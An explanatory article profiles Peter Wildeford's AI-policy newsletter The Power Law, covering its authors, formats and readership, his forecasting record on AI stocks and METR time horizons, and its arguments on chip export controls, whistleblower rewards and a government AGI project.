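# The Power Law: Peter Wildeford's Substack on AI and policy

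## What is The Power Law, who writes it and who reads it?

The Power Law is a free email newsletter on Substack about artificial intelligence, national security and US policy. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, publishes it, and colleagues occasionally contribute posts. A typical post explains the background to something in the news and argues for a view of what will happen next or what the US government should do. Some posts end with a forecast that gives the probability of a defined event happening by a given date.

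Wildeford announced the newsletter in a few lines on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. He offered readers who had liked his earlier writing "forecast-driven analysis about AI, national security, innovation, and emerging technology". The notice is undated, but the newsletter was running by 22 April 2025, when Hacker News users discussed *Forecaster reacts* (2025), his post on a paper by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

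Wildeford's description of the newsletter only hints at the reason for its name. It ends with "the powers - real and metaphorical - that shape our world", according to *The Power Law* page on Reletter, a commercial directory of newsletters. A power law is also a mathematical relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Wildeford may well have intended the pun, but his description doesn't mention the mathematical meaning.

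### The authors

Wildeford worked for five years as a data scientist and software engineer, and later co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where he worked when the newsletter began. He is now head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy organisation in Washington. MATS, a programme that pairs newer researchers with mentors in AI safety, gives this outline on its *Peter Wildeford* page for people applying to work under him.

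Wildeford changed jobs in 2026, but the exact month is unclear. AI:AM's *Peter Wildeford* page, for a live broadcast on 17 December 2025 in which he was a guest, lists him at IAPS. So does Reletter's copy of his author biography, which dates from about the middle of March 2026, though he may have left by then and not yet updated it.

The AI Policy Network is an advocacy group, which tries to get particular measures adopted, rather than a think tank, which mainly produces research. Wildeford tells applicants on the MATS page: "We do advocacy around AI safety, especially in DC." The network's founder, Daniel Colson, also runs a research organisation, the AI Policy Institute, whose staff page describes the network as "an advocacy and lobbying non-profit". According to Legis1, the network reported spending $349,000 on lobbying through the third quarter of its first year of federal lobbying. It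 spent $264,000 of that on its own team and the rest on an outside firm, Skyline Capitol, which has registered with Congress as its lobbyist.

The network that employs Wildeford builds support for policies to prepare the United States for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. This matters to readers because if he now publishes a high probability that superintelligence will arrive soon, he also helps make his employer's case, which a forecast about Venezuela would not do.

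The job change bears mainly on what Wildeford writes afterwards. IAPS had policy goals too, and his worries about AI came before the new job. In September 2025, while still at IAPS, he wrote in the subtitle of a book review that readers should be "at least a little doomy about AI". The posts with firm dates run only to February 2026, so most of the archive probably comes from his time at the think tank.

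Reletter lists two other authors, Erich Grunewald and Oscar Delaney. Grunewald is a senior researcher at IAPS who writes about compute (the computing power used to train and run AI, chiefly specialised chips in data centres) and export controls (the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China and some other countries). Delaney researches AI policy at IAPS and has "dabbled" in biosecurity and quantitative trading. His biography says he is speaking for himself; a post by an IAPS employee is not necessarily an IAPS position.

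Wildeford does most of the writing. In late September 2025, the home page of *The Power Law* (Wildeford, 2025) showed eight recent posts, six by him, two by Grunewald and none by Delaney.

### What it publishes

The Power Law mainly publishes news analysis. In *AI is probably not a bubble*, a full-length example from autumn 2025, Wildeford asks whether investors have put too much money into AI. He compares the growth in annualised revenue at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from $200 million in March 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025, with projected losses that reach $45 billion in 2028. He argues that the dot-com companies of the 1990s are a poor precedent because many of them lost money on every sale. He finds better precedents in Britain's railway boom of the 1840s and the telecommunications crash around 2000, when the technology worked but competing firms built more of it than customers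 would pay for soon enough.

Wildeford gives probabilities only after all this. He sees a roughly 30% chance of an AI-driven market correction within three years, with AI-heavy stocks falling by more than 20%. He thinks the most likely outcome, at about 55%, is that OpenAI renegotiates some of its deals and raises money on terms that dilute existing shareholders, while AI keeps improving enough to justify the investment.

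To check such numbers later, a reader needs two more terms. Resolution means deciding, by rules fixed beforehand, whether a forecast event happened. The rules for the 30% forecast would have to name the stocks that count as "AI-heavy", which the post does not do. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. No single post can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because almost any probability is compatible with either a crash or no crash.

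Some news posts contain no forecast. *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, published on 27 February 2026, covered a contract dispute between the US military and the AI company Anthropic on the day an ultimatum ran out, but gave no probability for any outcome. One reader complained in the comments that a forecast would have made the piece "stand out from all the other summaries". The newsletter also occasionally covers topics other than AI. In January 2026, Wildeford wrote about what would follow the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader.

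In "Forecaster reacts" posts, such as one on METR in April 2025, Wildeford responds to new research. Explainers are slower and more technical. Grunewald's "How AI Chips Are Made" came out on 5 September 2025, and IAPS's page of the same title is adapted from part of a longer report he wrote with Christopher Phenicie. The explainer helps show why the newsletter covers hardware so much. The research group Epoch AI estimates that about 40% of the growth in the compute used to train AI has come from using more chips, some 27% from better chips, and the remaining third from longer training runs.

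Wildeford also publishes lists of jobs. "40 new opportunities to shape AI policy", published on 25 August 2025, covers openings in research, government, engineering, media and several other fields. The word "new" suggests there was an earlier list, and he has advertised a list of over a dozen openings on LessWrong, where he told readers it was a good time to apply widely. At least part of his intended audience, then, is people who want to work on AI policy but have not yet found a job in it.

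Guest posts are another recurring item. In early 2026, Grunewald returned as a guest to argue that the government should pay whistleblowers who report export violations. By then, he and other members of the IAPS compute team had started their own blog, The Substrate. He had already argued for such payments in June 2025 in Lawfare, an outlet for writing on law and national security. That article, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025), proposed a scheme modeled on one at the US securities regulator.

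Two posts from September 2025 fit none of these formats. One, dated 18 September, is the review of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The other, dated 10 September, pointed readers to an interview with The Oracle, a newsletter from the betting market Polymarket, about forecasting. Wildeford (2025) promoted it on social media as an explanation of "why all your hot takes are probably wrong".

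The most unusual post is *My template for a quarterly review + plan*, from late December 2025, which does not discuss AI policy. It shares a document Wildeford made with Caroline Jeanmaire for setting personal goals every three months. The user reviews the past quarter, picks up to three major goals ("rocks") and two optional smaller ones ("pebbles"), and writes down in advance what to do when a likely obstacle comes up. The quick version takes about three hours.

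Neither available run of posts (eight from August and September 2025, and four from the following winter) includes a regular news roundup. Each post covers a single subject, so readers who want a weekly digest of AI news will probably need another newsletter.

### How often it appears

The Power Law has come out less often than the "twice weekly" listed by Reletter, which counted 61 issues by mid-March 2026. It published eight posts between 6 August and 25 September 2025, about one a week, and four from late December to 27 February, roughly one every three weeks.

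If the April 2025 post on METR was the first, the total of 61 issues averages about 1.4 a week up to the end of February 2026, and the newsletter must have published close to two a week outside those two slow stretches. An earlier launch would lower the average. Either way, "about weekly, with long gaps" describes the dated posts better than the directory's label does.

It is unclear whether the newsletter has published anything since March 2026. The post on the Pentagon is the latest with a firm date. Wildeford kept commenting in public, however. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, quotes him at length on Mythos, a new model from Anthropic. The quotation seems to come from social media, where he may now post much of his quick commentary.

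### Who reads it

The Power Law has no public subscriber count, which would be the most useful figure. Reletter shows its number only to customers who upgrade their accounts, and Wildeford's home page gave none in September 2025. The remaining evidence is indirect and uneven in quality.

The best evidence of who reads the newsletter comes from people who republished or discussed its posts. In January 2026 the team behind the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, republished the planning template with Wildeford's permission. *My template for a quarterly review + plan* (Wildeford, 2026) scored 57 in readers' votes there. Daily Planet, another newsletter, recommended the bubble post as "a thoughtful defense" and summarised its argument. In *AI Is a Winner* (2025), a blogger pointed readers to the same post on 13 November 2025 but objected to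 the "probably" in its title as a weasel word. But Wildeford put the chance of a sharp fall in AI stocks at 30%, so leaving out "probably" would have overstated his confidence.

These outlets are small, and the forum's community already takes a strong interest in AI risk. No official or outside think tank appears to have publicly cited the newsletter, and there is no direct evidence that anyone in government reads it. Wildeford's work in Washington makes government readers plausible, but he could brief congressional staff who don't subscribe to his Substack.

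Invitations are weaker evidence of who reads The Power Law, since a host may know Wildeford from somewhere else. The one closest to the subjects of his posts is a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The conversation starts with whether there is an AI bubble, then turns to forecasting and export controls, all of which he has written about. The MATS page also lists appearances on *Good Morning America* and *The Daily Show* and in *TIME* and *Politico*, which show that journalists and producers want to hear from him, though not necessarily because of The Power Law.

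Reaction counts are a weak measure of readership, because most newsletter readers never press the button. The eight posts on the September 2025 home page had between 23 and 119 reactions each, and the typical post had about 30. The most popular post was about what GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, meant for ordinary users, and the chip explainer had the fewest reactions. In the winter, the Maduro post got 142 reactions and the guest post on whistleblowers got 33. The posts with the most reactions were about events that were already widely discussed, while specialised policy work drew far fewer. That work could still matter more if the right few people read it, but reaction counts don't show who read a post.

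The newsletters Wildeford recommends are a guide to his own reading rather than data on his readers. He recommends a RAND series on the geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people), Helen Toner and Anton Leicht on the politics of AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. He also recommends Sentinel, where Nuño Sempere and a group of forecasters search each week's news for early signs of global catastrophe.

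## How does it turn news into forecasts, and how have they fared?

### The record behind "top forecaster"

The author line on Wildeford's posts calls him a top forecaster, "ranked top 1% every year since 2022", without naming the ranking. A Hacker News user discussing *Forecaster reacts* in April 2025 noticed the omission and guessed that the claim was based on some test or platform. The best match is a yearly contest run by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander picks questions on geopolitics, technology, economics and other subjects, and the forecasting website Metaculus hosts them. In 2025, entrants had until 31 January to submit probabilities, according to Metaculus' *Leaderboards*.

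Wildeford came 20th in the 2022 contest. In the 2023 contest, he came 65th in Blind Mode, in which people answered quickly without research, and 12th in Full Mode, in which they could research as much as they liked. Alexander put these results in the "98th-99th percentile" in *Who Predicted 2023?*, so the Blind Mode one probably fell just outside the top 1%. Alexander reported in *Open Thread 419* that Wildeford beat all 2,974 other entrants in the 2025 contest. Alexander gives no placing for 2024, but writes that Wildeford "regularly makes the top 20 or so".

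Coming first among nearly 3,000 people takes luck as well as skill. Wildeford's earlier placings are better evidence of skill than the win, because finishing near the top year after year is much harder to explain by luck. But the contest only tests questions that resolve within about a year, on subjects someone else chose. Alexander often relies on Wildeford's blog for his geopolitical opinions and thinks the results suggest his readers should too. That seems fair for next year's elections and wars, but the results are much weaker evidence that Wildeford can predict when AGI will arrive.

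### Base rates and trend lines

In September 2025 Polymarket published an interview with Wildeford titled "Nothing Ever Happens". The headline called him the "#3 Top Forecaster" but didn't say on which list. The title is a half-joking slogan among people who bet on the news. The idea is to start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, and to be suspicious of dramatic outcomes. If 5 in 100 comparable leaders lose power in a typical year, a forecaster would start at 5% for a leader in today's headlines and go higher only with evidence that this case is unusual. Alarming coverage is weak evidence, because most leaders who survive a crisis got alarming coverage too.

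The usual objection is that the rule fails when it matters most. Jacob Zucker's *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* uses Covid as an example. In January 2020, Vox tweeted that the new virus would not become a deadly pandemic, and Anthony Fauci, the leading US infectious disease official, said it was not a major threat to Americans. A forecaster who gives every new outbreak a 2% chance of becoming a pandemic may be perfectly calibrated over a lifetime and still leave readers unprepared when one does.

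On AI, Wildeford relies on a different habit, extending trends. In *GPT-5*, his August 2025 post on the OpenAI model of that name, he describes all forecasting as "looking at past trendlines and then continuing them out". Like the slogan, this assumes that nothing will break the existing pattern. For a government, that pattern is the same people staying in charge, while for AI it is a rate of improvement, and a few more years of steady doubling produce something very dramatic. The two habits can conflict, as Covid shows. Infections were already growing exponentially in early 2020, so extending the curve would have worked far better than expecting an ordinary year. A base rate can't determine which pattern is relevant, so the forecaster has to decide.

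### The AI bubble forecast, step by step

*AI is probably not a bubble* is a hard test of the method because Wildeford can't answer its question by extending a single trend line. He starts with the gap between OpenAI's revenue and its spending commitments. The company's contract with the cloud provider Oracle is worth $300 billion over five years from 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's annualised revenue when he wrote. OpenAI had also agreed to buy $90–100 billion of chips from AMD and $22.4 billion of cloud computing from CoreWeave, among other deals.

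To pay for all this, OpenAI would have to increase its annual revenue from about $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. Epoch AI found that only seven US companies had achieved that increase within a decade, and none in under seven years. OpenAI also projected losses totalling $116 billion, about five times Uber's peak accumulated losses.

He then describes circular financing. *Nvidia pours $100 billion into OpenAI* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported the largest of these deals on 22 September. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, invests in OpenAI. OpenAI spends the money on Nvidia chips and on computing from Oracle, which buys more Nvidia chips to provide it. Investors in Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD and Broadcom are therefore partly betting on OpenAI's future spending, and if OpenAI misses its revenue targets, the damage could spread through the stock market.

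Wildeford thinks the arrangement looks stranger than it is. He compares it to a car company lending a customer the money to buy one of its cars, which works as long as the customer repays. He also says that Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon could pay for their data centres from existing cash flow "without taking on debt". That claim has held up poorly, since Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon all sold large amounts of bonds in late 2025. They may well be able to afford the repayments, but borrowing spreads the risk to lenders.

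The historical comparisons explain how a crash could happen better than they show how likely one is. After the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830 and paid returns above 10% a year, investors rushed in. Parliament authorised more than 8,000 miles of new track between 1844 and 1847, companies laid parallel lines to the same places, and the market crashed in 1847. Wildeford argues that AI differs because data centres fill up as soon as they open, whereas much of the new track sat idle. But the first railway also did well, and its success drew in the money for the others, so full data centres in 2025 are weak evidence of demand for several times as many in 2028.

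He seems to lean towards optimism because of the potential payoff. A railway could only carry passengers and freight, while a company that built AGI might automate the whole economy. Even a small chance of that can justify a lot of spending, though investors also tell this kind of story in a bubble.

Wildeford then gives a 30% chance of an AI-driven fall in AI-heavy stocks and a 55% chance of renegotiated deals and continued progress, but neither number comes from the earlier steps. He gives no base rate for the fall, which is odd for a forecaster with his approach. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell more than 20% from a peak in 2018, 2020, 2022 and early 2025. On that record, a fall of this size within three years is more likely than not. A 30% forecast makes sense only if "AI-driven" rules out most of these falls, such as those that followed the pandemic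 and the 2025 tariffs.

Much therefore depends on a vague word. If AI stocks fall 25% in a month when interest rates rise and Nvidia's sales disappoint, two honest judges could disagree about the cause. It also matters that "AI-heavy" is undefined, because Nvidia alone is far more likely to fall 20% than a broad basket of companies. A resolvable version would specify an index, a close at least 20% below its previous high before a set date in autumn 2028, and who decides whether AI was the main cause.

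The 55% forecast is even harder to resolve because it has no deadline and combines several events. One is that AI progress should "justify continued investment", and investors rarely agree on whether it does. The two forecasts add up to 85%, and the post doesn't describe what happens in the remaining 15%.

### What the 30% means and how to score it

If the risk stays constant, a 30% chance over three years is about 11% a year. The market has to get through each year without the fall, so the yearly chance of avoiding it, multiplied by itself three times, must equal 70%:

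(1 − p)³ = 0.7, so p = 1 − 0.7^(1/3) ≈ 0.112.

The calculation is useful for updating the forecast. By December 2026, about 13 months of the period had passed. If the fall had not happened by then and nothing else had changed, the chance of it happening in the remaining 23 months would be about 20%. A forecaster who still said 30% would be more worried than before.

Once the question resolves, anyone can score the forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Wildeford's 30% would score (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if the fall happens and (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way, so Wildeford gains a little if there is no fall and loses more if there is one. One score shows little, but an average over dozens of forecasts starts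 to separate good forecasters from lucky ones.

The forecast runs until autumn 2028 and can be resolved earlier only if the market falls far enough. In his 2026 interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology*, Wildeford still argued that AI is not a bubble.

Readers of the original post made two serious objections. One wrote that a company's value depends on its profits, and rival AI models are so alike that customers can switch at will. The coding tool Cursor, for example, lets its users move between Claude, GPT and Gemini. AI could transform the economy and bring in hundreds of billions of dollars while competition wiped out profits and share prices collapsed. Interchangeable models seem to pose the same problem for AI companies that parallel track posed for the railways. Wildeford's post shows that customers will pay for AI, but it doesn't really answer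 whether any seller can keep its prices up.

The other reader objected to his use of METR's chart of AI progress to suggest that AI might automate the economy. The reader pointed out that the chart tracks tasks a model completes half the time, and that no employer would hand over a job to a model that fails that often. This objection also applies to his forecasts of AI progress, which rely on the same chart.

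### GPT-5 and the METR trend

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the task length at which a model's estimated success rate is 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. METR times them on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years.

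Wildeford's most precise forecast is about this measure. In a footnote to the GPT-5 post, he writes that his model predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. His prediction was about 27% too high, which puts it less than two and a half months ahead of the trend if time horizons double every seven months. That is a good result, but his range was wide enough to allow for a fairly large miss, and he gives the prediction alongside the answer, which is less convincing than publishing it beforehand.

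In the same post, Wildeford forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined $32 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025, nearly double the roughly $17 billion projected when the year began. This forecast would be easy to score because he names the companies and, following a Metaculus question, defines the figure as their December revenue multiplied by 12. The bubble forecast, written a few months later, is less clearly defined.

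Wildeford concluded that his median date for AGI should stay at 2033 because GPT-5 had landed on trend. The median is the date he thought AGI was as likely to arrive before as after. A reader objected that the median should move later. AGI could take many decades but can't arrive in the past, so the average of a forecaster's possible dates usually falls later than the median. If an on-trend model reduces the uncertainty without changing the average, the median should move closer to that later date. The reasoning is correct if the average stays the same, but it may not. Evidence that progress hasn't stalled mostly rules out very late dates, which makes the average earlier and could leave the median about where it was.

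Other forecasters read GPT-5 similarly at the time. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely, because models had not reached the eight-hour horizon that very fast progress might have brought by then. Wildeford also took GPT-5 as strong evidence against a sudden leap from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting problems and getting feedback.

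Both were right that no leap had come by August 2025, but progress then sped up. According to a January piece for METR (2026), time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which works out to a doubling about every three and a half months. Under the old seven-month trend, they would have grown only about 2.4 times. The gap is large even allowing for imprecise measurements, and a forecaster who extended the old trend would have been too cautious.

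This is the opposite of the error that critics of *Forecaster reacts* expected. One Hacker News user called forecasters "grifters" who fool people unaware that an exponential looks like the bottom half of an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The warning is sound in general, and the curve may yet flatten, but so far it has steepened. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a combative attack on extrapolating from METR's results, added the note "It looks like I was wrong!" in 2026.

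Another user's criticism is harder to answer. In *Forecaster reacts*, Wildeford argued that AI's skill at software overstates progress towards AGI, because automatic tests make that skill unusually easy to train. The user replied that software matters because AI that can program speeds up the research that produces better AI. Wildeford may be right that other skills lag behind programming, but they can catch up quickly if the research accelerates.

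The complaint about 50% success is partly right. In METR's original results, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, but models succeeded almost every time only on tasks that took people less than four minutes. The length of the tasks they almost always complete grows along with the headline figure but remains much shorter. The January post for METR also warns that a time horizon does not measure how long an AI can work independently, and that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

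Some of the test tasks may also be too easy because models have seen the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in the chart's main task collection have public solutions, which are probably in the models' training data. It is unclear how many of those tasks METR used.

In 2026, at least one of the forecasters who had interpreted GPT-5 as Wildeford did moved their forecast earlier. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its author's probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. Full automation of AI research is not the same as AGI, and a 2033 median still gives substantial probability to earlier dates. But Wildeford chose 2033 because progress was on trend, and the trend he was using has since proved too slow.

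### Venezuela, a withdrawn prediction and the missing scorecard

Three months after US forces captured Venezuela's leader in January 2026, his political movement was still in power, which fits the view that "nothing ever happens". According to Prediction Hunt's *Maduro at 57% in Venezuela Leadership Market as Chavista Regime Consolidates* (2026), the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, controlled the executive, her brother led the National Assembly and the army had stayed loyal. On 2 April the United States lifted its sanctions on Rodríguez. It is unclear what probabilities, if any, Wildeford gave in his January post about what would follow the capture, so he can't be credited with a forecast here.

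Betting on Venezuela's leadership also moved oddly. Three months after Maduro's capture, his price in one market rose 38 points in three days to 57%. Such a price may depend as much on the market's rules about who counts as leader as on events in Caracas.

Wildeford has publicly taken back at least one prediction. When Nvidia announced its OpenAI investment in September 2025, he looked ahead in a Twitter thread to training runs using 10 gigawatts of power, with models perhaps 20 to 100 times larger than GPT-5. Mowshowitz quoted part of the thread in *OpenAI Shows Us The Money*. Wildeford also expected OpenAI's 10-gigawatt cluster to be running around 2027–2028. A LessWrong user replied that no such cluster was planned. Nvidia had agreed to invest in stages as OpenAI added each gigawatt, across many data centres that would not work as a single training system, and much of the capacity would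 serve customers.

Wildeford withdrew the prediction, apologised and said that he had spoken "too quickly". He deserves credit for doing so in public. The forecast was wrong because it was about a cluster that nobody planned to build. He made the forecast on social media, so it doesn't count against the newsletter's record. However, the bubble post a few weeks later listed Nvidia's $100 billion among OpenAI's deals without mentioning that the money depended on new capacity being built.

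The Power Law doesn't appear to have published a scored review of its own forecasts. Wildeford compared his GPT-5 prediction with the result, but one favourable comparison doesn't show how his forecasts have fared overall. The blog Planned Obsolescence, by contrast, made forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and reported the following month that those about software engineering already felt "much too conservative". A scored review of The Power Law would need to include every forecast, from the 30% on AI stocks to the 34% on a government AGI project, with its date, resolution rule and result.

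## What does it argue the US government should do about advanced AI?

Wildeford and Grunewald want the US government to keep its best AI chips out of China and to pass laws on how the military uses AI. The newsletter expresses more caution about a Manhattan Project for AGI. These positions depend on how dangerous advanced AI is. Wildeford addressed that question in his September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

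### How worried to be

According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book has three explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty to stop all work that could produce superintelligence. Soares told The Spectator that countries should back the treaty with military force and, as a last resort, be prepared to bomb data centres, even in a rogue state with nuclear weapons.

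According to Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Wildeford found the book's central claims overconfident and warned about the costs of shutting down AI development. Wildeford describes himself as "very optimistic" about AGI and superintelligence, but he also thinks that surviving them will take "a healthy dose of paranoia", that people don't yet have enough of it, and that the book helps supply it.

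The third premise, that every plan short of a ban fails, matters most for policy. If it is true, export controls only change which country builds the system that kills everyone. Wildeford's proposals make sense only if some plan short of a ban could work, because then it is worth gaining time and having competent regulators.

A lower estimate of the risk doesn't necessarily justify carrying on, though. Another reviewer, Nostream, put the risk at 10–20%, and Mowshowitz replied that at those odds he would still favour not building superintelligence for a while, if there were a way to stop. To disagree, Wildeford would have to show that stopping would be worse than accepting a risk of that size, or that nobody could enforce a halt. The scientist Michael Nielsen argued in his own review that even a superintelligence that people could control would be extremely destabilising, which weakens the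 hope that the United States will be safe if it builds superintelligence first.

By September 2026, the AI companies themselves sounded alarmed. Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, describes talk of doomsday among executives and developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Wildeford's call for more paranoia now looks much less unusual than it did a year earlier. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't, which is a reason to want government involved.

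### From chips to national advantage

Grunewald makes the newsletter's main argument for export controls in *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, which IAPS also published. AI companies need chips to train models, run experiments and serve users. For over a decade, models trained with more compute have performed better. Better models, and more copies of them, bring economic and military advantages. Restricting a rival country's supply of chips can therefore hold it back at each of these stages.

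Grunewald compares compute to oil. OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, and a flagship Nvidia chip costs three times as much as one did five years earlier, after adjusting for inflation. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15%. The supply chain is unusually easy to control. Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that TSMC needs to print them.

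In the oil comparison, Grunewald cites the 1941 US embargo on Japan as an example of how denying it oil helped the Allies. But Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a few months after the embargo, partly because it needed to seize oil elsewhere before its reserves ran out. A reader of the post on Wildeford's newsletter asked for the odds of Chinese military action in Taiwan within three years. That was a good question because a war there could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips, including America's.

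Another reader raised the telecoms crash, when better technology left much of the new optical fibre unused. If a breakthrough let most users get by with a tenth of the compute, chips might stop being scarce. Grunewald replies that greater efficiency has so far increased demand. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, matched the 2023 model GPT-4 for about a tenth of the training cost, but developers used such savings to train larger models and serve more people. No such glut of chips has appeared yet. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says TSMC's capacity is still tight even with annual investment near the top of a $52–56 billion range.

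### Do the controls help China in the long run?

In summer 2025 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-4.5, a cheap open model that critics treated as proof that US export controls had failed. An op-ed that Telecom Live reposted as *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* stressed that the model ran on only eight Nvidia H20 chips. The Power Law took the opposite view in a post titled "Z.ai and Huawei aren't defeating US export controls".

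The op-ed's example is weak evidence for its conclusion. Running a copy of the model on eight chips is far easier than training it or serving millions of users. The H20 is also an American chip, which Nvidia had just regained permission to sell in China. A Chinese company doing well with it shows that American chips are useful, which is why Grunewald wants to restrict them.

A more serious objection is that controls push China to build its own industry. The Brookings Institution's John Villasenor argued that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that China would eventually have both efficient algorithms and its own advanced chips. Grunewald replies that if having less compute were an advantage, companies would be selling their chips and countries would be taxing chip imports. This is a good answer to the claim that scarcity helps AI developers, but it doesn't address the worry about Chinese chipmakers,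 who gain the customers Nvidia can't sell to.

Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter export controls deepen the dependence that drives China's efforts in AI. A critic in Tech Policy Press accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese projects but thinks they will produce a stronger competitor if Chinese firms respond by investing in alternatives.

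But China wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. It launched its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, seven years before the main US restrictions on AI chips. The United States and its allies also restrict exports of the machines that Chinese companies need to make replacements. Miller points out in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* that these restrictions affect memory as well as processors. ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's leading maker of the fast memory that AI chips need, can't buy EUV machines or several other advanced tools. The controls therefore increase demand for Chinese chips but also make them harder to produce.

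Whether the controls are worthwhile depends largely on when AGI arrives. They may slow China for some years but leave it with a stronger industry later. That trade-off is attractive to someone who, like Wildeford, has a median estimate of 2033 for AGI, because the years that matter most come soon. If AGI is several decades away, the critics have the better argument.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), independent measures place it within one generation of the best American models, which would disappoint anyone who expected the controls to keep Chinese models far behind. Eleven days after the announcement, Moonshot released the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

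The hardware gap is much wider. *Where Are They Now*, from the newsletter Eye on China, estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell design has about three times the processing power of Huawei's best chip. But it also describes a Chinese model that ran on hardware from eight domestic chipmakers the day it came out, although its developers probably trained it partly on Nvidia chips. So China seems to be replacing American chips faster for running models than for training them.

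This weakens Grunewald's argument less than a simple comparison of the best models would suggest. A company with few chips can still train one excellent model, but it can't run as many experiments or serve as many users. Releasing the weights avoids part of this problem, because users abroad then supply their own chips. Sharma thinks China is giving models away to sell the technology around them, as Huawei did with telecoms equipment.

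US policy has also become less consistent. In December 2025 the government approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. It is harder to judge whether strict controls work now that the US has loosened them. Miller concludes that six years of restrictions have given the US a commanding lead in important parts of the competition, but that the effect may not last.

### Paying people to report smuggling

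Controls also fail if smugglers can get around them. In May 2026 Fortune reported on court records accusing three people of conspiring to smuggle controlled chips, and the number of such cases is growing. Grunewald's guest post on paying whistleblowers addresses this problem. In his Lawfare article, he lists employees of server makers, distributors, resellers and foreign data centres among the potential whistleblowers. They can notice when a shipment has gone to the wrong place, which an official in Washington usually can't.

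The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would turn the idea into law. According to IAPS's *Issue Brief*, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and would have to investigate if it was. Penalties would go into a fund that pays whistleblowers and covers the cost of checking their reports. IAPS expects the programme to raise more than it costs.

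That seems plausible when the violator is a large American company, but less so when the buyer is a foreign shell company that disappears before anyone can collect a fine. Even so, the proposal is among the newsletter's best because it doesn't depend on winning the larger argument about China. Anyone who wants some export controls should want people to obey them. However, whistleblowers can't do anything about chips that the government has agreed to sell.

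### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The Power Law's post "Should the US do a Manhattan Project for AGI?" gives a 34% chance of a government-led project and warns against treating one as inevitable. The figure comes from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report on a three-hour online workshop that IAPS held with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. It is the average of the participants' answers, not Wildeford's personal forecast, though he trained them in calibration.

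The question was narrower than the post's title. Participants assumed that an American developer would be the first to build "AIR-10", an AI system that makes leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster, and would do so by the end of 2035. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it. To qualify, the government would have to decide when training started and stopped, and obtain the finished model to use as it wished. Buying a model that a company had already built would not count.

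The 34% is therefore conditional on an American AIR-10 by 2035, and is not the chance that a government-led project succeeds by then. If the chance of an American AIR-10 by 2035 is 60%, for example, the chance that this happens and the government leads the project is 0.60 × 0.34, or about 20%.

Participants thought the most likely form of government project was a consortium of several labs (14%), followed by a contract with a single company (9%). They gave 4% each to a government lab and to nationalising a company partway through, and 3% to legally compelling a company to build the system. If a government project succeeded, they saw a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it.

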